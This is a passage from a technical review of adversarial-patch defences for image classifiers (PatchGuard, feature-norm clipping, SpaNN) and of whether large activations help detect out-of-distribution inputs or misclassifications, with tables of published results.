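They tested this with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, 59.9% of positions already favoured a wrong class, though the network still classified most of the photographs correctly. The patch raised the share to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The votes for the wrong class also tended to be extremely large, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their size from the effect of their number.

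A patch's influence is nevertheless concentrated. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, a different group from the one behind FeatureNorm, model it as a bell-shaped curve that falls off with distance from the patch. They then estimate how large the change must be. Let f be the vector of responses at one position of the final map in the clean image, and let d be the change that the patch causes there. The attack can succeed only if roughly

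√2 · (sum of the lengths of d over all positions) > sum of the lengths of f over all positions

The √2 comes from assuming that the two classes' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so the most effective change points towards the wrong class and away from the right one. The estimate also assumes that clean vectors point exactly towards the right class. Real vectors don't, which makes the attack easier, so the formula is not a strict lower limit.

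If a patch affected exactly four of 49 positions equally, each change would have to be about 8.7 times as long as the average clean vector. Yu, Chen and colleagues measured a more gradual spread in ResNet-50, which lowers the required ratio at the centre of the patch to 2.2. When they placed patches covering 5% of the image on ImageNet photographs, the ratio exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the photographs. The longest response vector in the final map was also clearly longer in patched images than in clean ones.

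The effect grows through the network. The average ratio was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of ResNet-50's four stages, so a detector that looks for abnormally long response vectors should work better in late layers.

### Masking the strongest window

PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, makes sure that a patch can reach only a few positions and then ignores the most suspicious ones. It uses networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17, a relative of ResNet-50 in which each position depends on just 17 by 17 pixels. A patch p pixels wide can then affect a square of at most w by w positions:

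w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. For a patch 22 pixels wide, about 1% of the image, with r = 17 and s = 8, w is 5. BagNet-17's map has 26 by 26 positions, so the patch can affect at most 25 of 676 votes.

For each class separately, PatchGuard then does the following:

1. Replace negative votes with zero.
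2. Find the w by w window with the highest total for the class.
3. If the window contains more than a share T of all the votes for the class, set the votes in it to zero.
4. Add up the remaining votes.

The class with the highest remaining total wins. In the cat example, a two by two window would remove all the votes for "toaster". "Cat" would lose at most four of its 45 units and still win by at least 41 to 0.

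The algorithm also has an upper limit for each vote, but it is infinite by default. PatchGuard therefore relies on the votes being concentrated in one place and does not check whether a vote is abnormally high compared with those in training images.

The default value of T is 0, so PatchGuard masks a window for every class with any votes. This allows a simple proof that limits what a patch can do:

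1. Let t be the votes for a wrong class outside the patch's window, which the attacker cannot change, and let e be the votes inside it.
2. PatchGuard removes the window with the highest total, e′. The patch's own window is one of the candidates, so e′ is at least as large as e.
3. The remaining total is t + e − e′, which is at most t.

The patch cannot raise the wrong class's final total above t, however strong it makes the votes for that class. The attacker can also erase all votes for the right class inside the patch's window, and PatchGuard may mask another window of votes for that class. If the right class still wins after both losses for every possible patch location, the prediction is certified, meaning that no patch up to the assumed size can change it.

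The table gives the accuracy of BagNet-17 with PatchGuard. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes.

| Training set | Patch size | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

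Most of the loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs comes from BagNet-17's small receptive field. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.1%, while BagNet-17 without masking reached 56.5%. Masking lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 points.

Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence, squeezes every vote into the range from −1 to 1 without masking any. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image, compared with 32.3% for PatchGuard. One reason, according to Xiang and colleagues, is that clipping keeps part of the patch's contribution while masking removes it. They also trained their network specifically to increase its certified accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking instead of clipping.

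### Clipping the response vector at each position

Yu, Chen and colleagues wanted a defence for ordinary networks. After each block of layers, they shorten any response vector that is too long compared with the others in the same image:

new length = min( old length, α · average length over all positions )

The vector's direction stays the same, and α is typically 1.0 to 1.1. They then pass the training images through the network once more to update the batch normalization statistics.

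If vector lengths count as votes in the cat example, four patch vectors of length 12 would beat 45 clean vectors of length 1, by 48 to 45. The average length is 1.9, so clipping with α = 1.1 limits each vector to a length of 2.1, and the patch contributes only 8.4. But the patch also raises the average, and therefore the limit, so with a single clipping step, patch vectors longer than about 114 would still win. Clipping after every block makes such lengths much harder to reach.

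The researchers tested the defence on two attacks, the original Adversarial Patch and a variant called LaVAN. In both cases, the attacker knew about the clipping and optimized the patch against the clipped network. The table gives classification accuracy:

| Network and training set | Defence | Clean images | Adversarial Patch | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | none | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
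| ResNet-50, ImageNet | clipping | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | none | 77.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | clipping | 74.3% | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | none | 71.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | clipping | 65.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | none | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

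Limiting the lengths of the vectors stopped most of the attacks, even though the attacker could search for a patch that works without long vectors. This is the most direct evidence that patches depend on strong responses.

These figures are not guaranteed, since another attack might succeed more often, whereas PatchGuard's certified accuracy holds for every patch up to the stated size. When Yu, Chen and colleagues added PatchGuard's masking to an ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy under the Adversarial Patch attack was only 33.8%. That setup also lacks PatchGuard's guarantee because ResNet-50's receptive field is too large.

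The defence was less effective when its assumptions did not hold. Accuracy under LaVAN (with α = 1.0) fell from 58.3% to 55.4% when the patch was four times as wide as it was high, which spreads its influence along one dimension. It fell to 50.6% when the attacker designed a separate patch for each image.

### Real objects also produce concentrated responses

Clipping also shortens long response vectors in clean images, which lowered accuracy on those images by 2.8 points for ResNet-50 and 6.1 for MobileNet-V2. It can fail when the true object produces weak responses. In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the patch still determined the predicted class after clipping, probably because the sauce had too little texture to produce strong responses.

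Some networks depend on high votes from a few positions. Xiang and colleagues capped votes at 5 in networks trained on ImageNette and tested them on images without patches. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%, but BagNet-17's fell from 95.9% to 87.9%, and that of BagNet-9, which has an even smaller receptive field, fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. In networks with small receptive fields, few positions recognize the object, so those positions, like a patch, need high votes to outweigh the rest.

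PatchGuard's window would therefore make a poor alarm. The threshold T trades false alarms against protection, as these results for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch show:

| Threshold T | Clean images with a masked window | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 95.5% | 38.7% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 95.5% | 6.2% |

At the lowest threshold above zero, PatchGuard still masked a window in 22.9% of clean images. Raising the threshold enough to avoid nearly all false alarms cut certified accuracy by more than half. But masking a window in every clean image lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, because the rest of the image is usually enough for a correct prediction. As with ReAct, suppressing high activations can help even when using them to raise an alarm would not.

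Some OOD detectors, such as CORES and the peak-to-average score of Wan and colleagues, treat strong, concentrated responses as evidence that an input is in-distribution. A patch that produces such responses could therefore make an image score as more in-distribution, depending on the layer and, for CORES, on whether the patch activates the selected filters.

### Detecting patches from the pattern of activity

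Other methods try to find the patch from the network's activations. Themis marks positions in the first convolutional layer where the activation exceeds a threshold, and looks for areas with many marked positions. It then covers each of these areas and checks whether the network's output changes. Z-Mask compares activations in shallow and deep layers with statistics from clean images, and masks areas where activations are unusually high.

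In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that a single activation threshold is brittle because the best value depends on the dataset, the network and the attack, and because an attacker who knows the threshold can design a patch that looks normal at that value. They added one, two or four patches to each of 3,334 ImageNet photographs and passed the images through ResNet-50. At some thresholds, the number of strongly active positions separated clean from patched images, but at others the two groups overlapped.

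Their own detector uses many thresholds at once:

1. Add up the outputs of all channels in the first convolutional layer, which gives one map M.
2. For each of several values β between 0 and 1, mark the positions where M is at least β times its highest value.
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters.
4. For each β, record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies.
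5. Pass the resulting curves to a small neural network that classifies the image as clean or patched.

The detector's accuracy for image classification was at least 96.64%, regardless of the number of patches. Multiple patches are difficult for methods like Themis, which assumes at most one per image. Multiple patches also need less extreme responses. In the cat example, two patches affecting four positions each would need a response of only about 5.1 per position.

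SpaNN responds to how activity is distributed over the image, not to its absolute strength. Each threshold is a fraction of the image's own maximum, so doubling every value in M leaves the marked positions unchanged. SpaNN's success therefore does not show that patches produce abnormally high responses in the first layer.

Detectors trained on known patches may also miss new ones. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) calls high accuracy on known patches "a false sense of security". Simple classifiers used features from a VGG network or a vision transformer to separate clean from patched images, and were tested on patches absent from their training data. The effective classifiers averaged at least 85% accuracy on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and 82% on ImageNet. Transformer features worked better on new patches than VGG features did. The classifiers could use any pattern in the features, so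 we can't tell from their accuracy how much high activations contributed.

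## Whether large responses predict wrong answers

A response threshold is useful in practice if the images it flags are ones the classifier gets wrong. Most OOD studies instead test whether a detector flags unfamiliar images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training images is arguably unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the right answer. If the classifier labels a familiar bear "ape", the answer is wrong, but standard OOD tests still count accepting the image as correct.

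High and ordinary responses can each accompany right and wrong answers:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High response | a perfect picture of a cat with an unusually large feature norm | a cat next to a sticker that makes the network answer "toaster" |
| Ordinary response | a purse with a clearly visible buckle | a purse without a buckle, labelled as something else |

An upper limit on responses wrongly flags the cat and fails to flag the purse without a buckle. Images of unknown classes always belong in the right-hand column, because the network has no correct label for them.

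### Feature norm and accuracy

The length of the response vector (the feature norm) affects a network's confidence but, if bias terms are ignored, not which class it predicts. *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks* (2021) reports that nine ImageNet networks lost little accuracy when all response vectors and class weight vectors had the same length.

Training can still link norm to accuracy. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) notes that longer feature vectors reliably lower the loss only when the image is correctly classified. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.31, and doubling the responses lowers it to 0.13. If the second is correct, doubling raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. Training can therefore lower the loss by strengthening responses that lead to right answers and weakening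 those that lead to wrong ones.

Measurements only partly support this. In *A Softmax-free Loss Function Based on Predefined Optimal-distribution of Latent Features* (2021), networks classified images significantly more accurately when their feature vectors had above-average norms than when the norms were below average. These networks used a cosine loss, so the result may not hold for ordinary training. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* reports a similar pattern for a CIFAR-10 network, in which images whose feature vectors had a common direction tended to have larger norms and were more often classified correctly.

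Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and found that the sum of its pooled responses did not help separate right from wrong answers on those classes. None of these studies links large norms to mistakes, but comparing images above and below the average norm could miss a small group with extreme norms.

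### Mistakes that go with weak responses

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) looked for individual features that predict a ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet. Their features are the pooled responses of a second, adversarially trained ResNet-50, which people find easier to interpret. For each class, they selected the 20 features most informative about whether the first network was wrong. They then used a decision tree to choose a feature and a threshold.

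The network mislabelled 30.9% of the purses. It mislabelled 41.8% of those with a response below 0.36 in a channel that seems to detect buckles. The paper's figures imply that about 47% of the purses were below this threshold and that the network mislabelled 21.0% of those above it.

In a second example, 20.9% of the images that the network labelled "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, were labelled wrongly. The error rate was 31.8% for images whose response fell below the threshold in a channel that seems to detect dog collars, which implies a rate of 16.3% for those above it. In both examples, labels were more often correct when the response was strong, so an upper limit on responses would flag the images less likely to be wrong.

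Such rules are less useful for detecting errors than for explaining them, which is what Singla and colleagues intended them to do. They counted a rule as valid if it found a group of images with an error rate more than 10 points above the class average and more than 20% of the class's errors. With one feature per rule, they found a valid rule for 59.6% of classes when they grouped images by true label, but for only 21.1% when they grouped them by predicted label, the only label available to a detector in use. Rules with up to three features raised that share to 64.9%, so combinations of responses were more informative than single ones. Some of these rules may rely on strong responses, but all of them use a second network's features, so they don't directly test the classifier's own filters.

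### OOD scores applied to misclassified images

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the top softmax probability to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar images. Later work mostly treated the two tasks separately, as *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, brought them together again by applying OOD scores to misclassified images of known classes. (They are a different group from the one that proposed typical ranges for each channel.) In the table, the AUROC is the probability that a correctly classified image scores higher than a misclassified one:

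| Network and training set | Top softmax probability | Energy score | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 84.72% | 79.86% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 90.47% | 92.16% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 89.21% | 89.93% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.91% | 76.80% | 74.87% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 88.50% | 85.05% | 85.43% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.20% | 78.03% | 68.05% |

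The energy score was worse than the softmax probability in all six rows. Clipping the responses improved the energy score in three and worsened it in the other three. The researchers saw similar harm from OOD methods on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

All the energy AUROCs are far above 50%, so high energy scores usually accompany right answers. Treating high scores as a sign of error would therefore do much worse than chance, with an AUROC of 15.28% in the first row. These results concern the class scores, and a single channel could still behave differently.

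Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict between the two tasks by comparing the best possible rules for them. To avoid wrong answers, a classifier should reject an image x when

highest probability of any class, given x < 1 − c

where c is the cost of rejecting an image, relative to a cost of 1 for a wrong answer. To avoid unfamiliar images, it should reject x when

(density of familiar images at x) / (density of unfamiliar images at x) ≤ (1 − π) / π

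where π is the share of familiar images among all inputs.

Suppose a single number describes each image, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. At 0, each class has a probability of 50%, so the network is likely to make mistakes. At 5, the second class has a probability of practically 100%, but familiar images are about 24 times rarer than at 0. If unfamiliar images are equally common at both points, the first rule rejects 0 and accepts 5, while the second rejects 5 before 0. An image that produces an abnormally strong response in favour of one class is like the point at 5. It may be unfamiliar, but it is far from the region where the network confuses the two classes.

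Xia and Bouganis found that this conflict can make an OOD detector look better than it is. On their ResNet-50, with plant photographs as the unfamiliar images, the energy score beat the softmax probability on the usual OOD test, but it was no better at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones. It did better on the test because it scored misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones, and the test counts every familiar image as one to accept.

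### Blurred, noisy and redrawn images

Blur and noise provide another test because they cause mistakes on familiar classes. Jaeger and colleagues applied 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared the top softmax probability with the top class score. Unlike the softmax probability, the top class score retains the overall level of the scores.

Their metric is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose four images, ordered from the highest score to the lowest, have the answers right, right, wrong and right. Accepting one, two, three or all four of them gives error rates of 0, 0, 33% and 25%, an average of 14.6%. If the wrong answer had the lowest score, the average would be 6.3%. These are the results for convolutional networks:

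| Training set and test images | Top softmax probability | Top class score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.56% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers | 42.9% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 27.0% |

The researchers left misclassified familiar images out of the rows with unfamiliar images. The top class score helped with some unfamiliar images but not with corrupted ones. On a vision transformer, it was worse than the softmax probability for corrupted images from both datasets.

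Numerical precision can distort such comparisons. When one class's logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, its softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the network's most confident answers can't be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the softmax probability's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.85% to 94.90%. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their comparison. Studies that don't may weaken the softmax baseline and make response-based scores look better by comparison.

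Their tests don't include sketches or paintings. Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's later layers respond more weakly to redrawn objects, as they do to rotated and noisy images. This is a reason to look for weak responses rather than strong ones, but the researchers didn't test whether the images with the weakest responses were the ones the network misclassified.

### How many alarms are correct

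ReAct's average FPR95 of 31.43% means that it catches 68.57% of unfamiliar images when it wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are OOD. ReAct flags about 69 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only about 12% of the alarms are correct. If 1,000 of the images are OOD, it flags 686 of them and 450 familiar images, and about 60% of the alarms are correct. In general,

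share of correct alarms = p · (1 − FPR95) / ( p · (1 − FPR95) + 0.05 · (1 − p) )

where p is the share of OOD images. The table applies this formula to several detectors on ResNet-50. The third row uses the result of Yang and colleagues, whose eight test sets include three with near-OOD images:

| Detector | FPR95 | Correct alarms at 1% OOD | Correct alarms at 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 58.41% | 8% | 48% |
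| ReAct | 31.43% | 12% | 60% |
| ReAct, with near-OOD sets | 49.9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perfect detection at this threshold | 0% | 17% | 69% |

If 1% of images were OOD, even a detector that caught all of them would raise mostly false alarms, because the FPR95 threshold rejects 5% of familiar images. A threshold that caused fewer false alarms would miss more OOD images, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many more.

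More of the alarms are useful if the purpose is to catch wrong answers, because the classifier also mislabels familiar images. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 mislabels 24.92% of ImageNet test images, which would be about 2,467 of the 9,900 familiar ones here. If the 495 flagged familiar images were a random sample of the 9,900, about 123 would have wrong labels. Counting these and the 69 flagged OOD images, about 34% of the alarms would be useful. But the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, and about a quarter of familiar images are misclassified, so it can't catch most mistakes. Even if all 495 had wrong labels, the detector would catch only 564 of the 2,567 images with wrong answers, or 22%.

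Since ReAct never treats a high response as a warning, none of these figures measure how well a threshold on individual filters would work.

### Mistakes within the normal range

Suppose a network confidently labels a photograph of a wolf "husky". The filters for fur, pointed ears and snow may all respond as they do to real huskies. In that case, no response is unusually high compared with those for the training set, or even for the predicted class. The softmax probability helps detect the error only if "wolf" is a close second. If the penultimate layer's responses are identical to those for a real husky, no detector that uses only this layer can tell the two images apart. It would need other information, such as the responses of an earlier layer or a second network.

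A useful alarm therefore has to add something that the classifier's confidence doesn't already contain, without weakening what the confidence reveals about mistakes. Xia and Bouganis designed a method, SIRC, to do this. It combines a confidence S1, such as the top softmax probability, with a second score S2, such as the sum of the pooled responses:

combined score = −(maximum of S1 − S1) · (1 + exp(−b · (S2 − a)))

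They set a to three standard deviations below the average S2 on familiar images, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. An image with 90% confidence and an average S2 gets a score of −0.105. Raising S2 by three standard deviations barely changes this, to −0.100. An S2 five standard deviations below average lowers the score to −0.84, about the same as for an image with 20% confidence and an average S2. A weak total response can therefore outweigh high confidence, while a strong one has almost no effect. Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or outperformed the softmax probability at rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar images together.

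Another version of SIRC does treat large values as a warning. It measures the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. A large value suggests an unusual combination of features, even if no single filter exceeds its normal range.

The second score in Yang and colleagues' detector, CORE, ignores length. CORE splits the feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to that vector, then compares the remainder's direction with the average for that class. Suppose the class's weight vector is (1, 0, 0) and its usual remainder points along (0, 1, 0). Two images with the feature vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have the same norm, the same highest response and the same score for the class. The second score still separates them, because the first image's remainder points in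 the usual direction and the second's is at right angles to it.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this comparison alone had an AUROC of 84.3% for OOD images, versus 82.0% for the energy score, and adding the two scores raised it to 86.7%. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.30 and 0.40) in the two cases the researchers plotted, so each could catch images the other missed. The same comparison might catch the wolf if the wolf's remainder pointed in a direction more typical of wolves than of huskies. Yang and colleagues tested CORE only on OOD images, so it is not known whether it also catches confusions between familiar classes.
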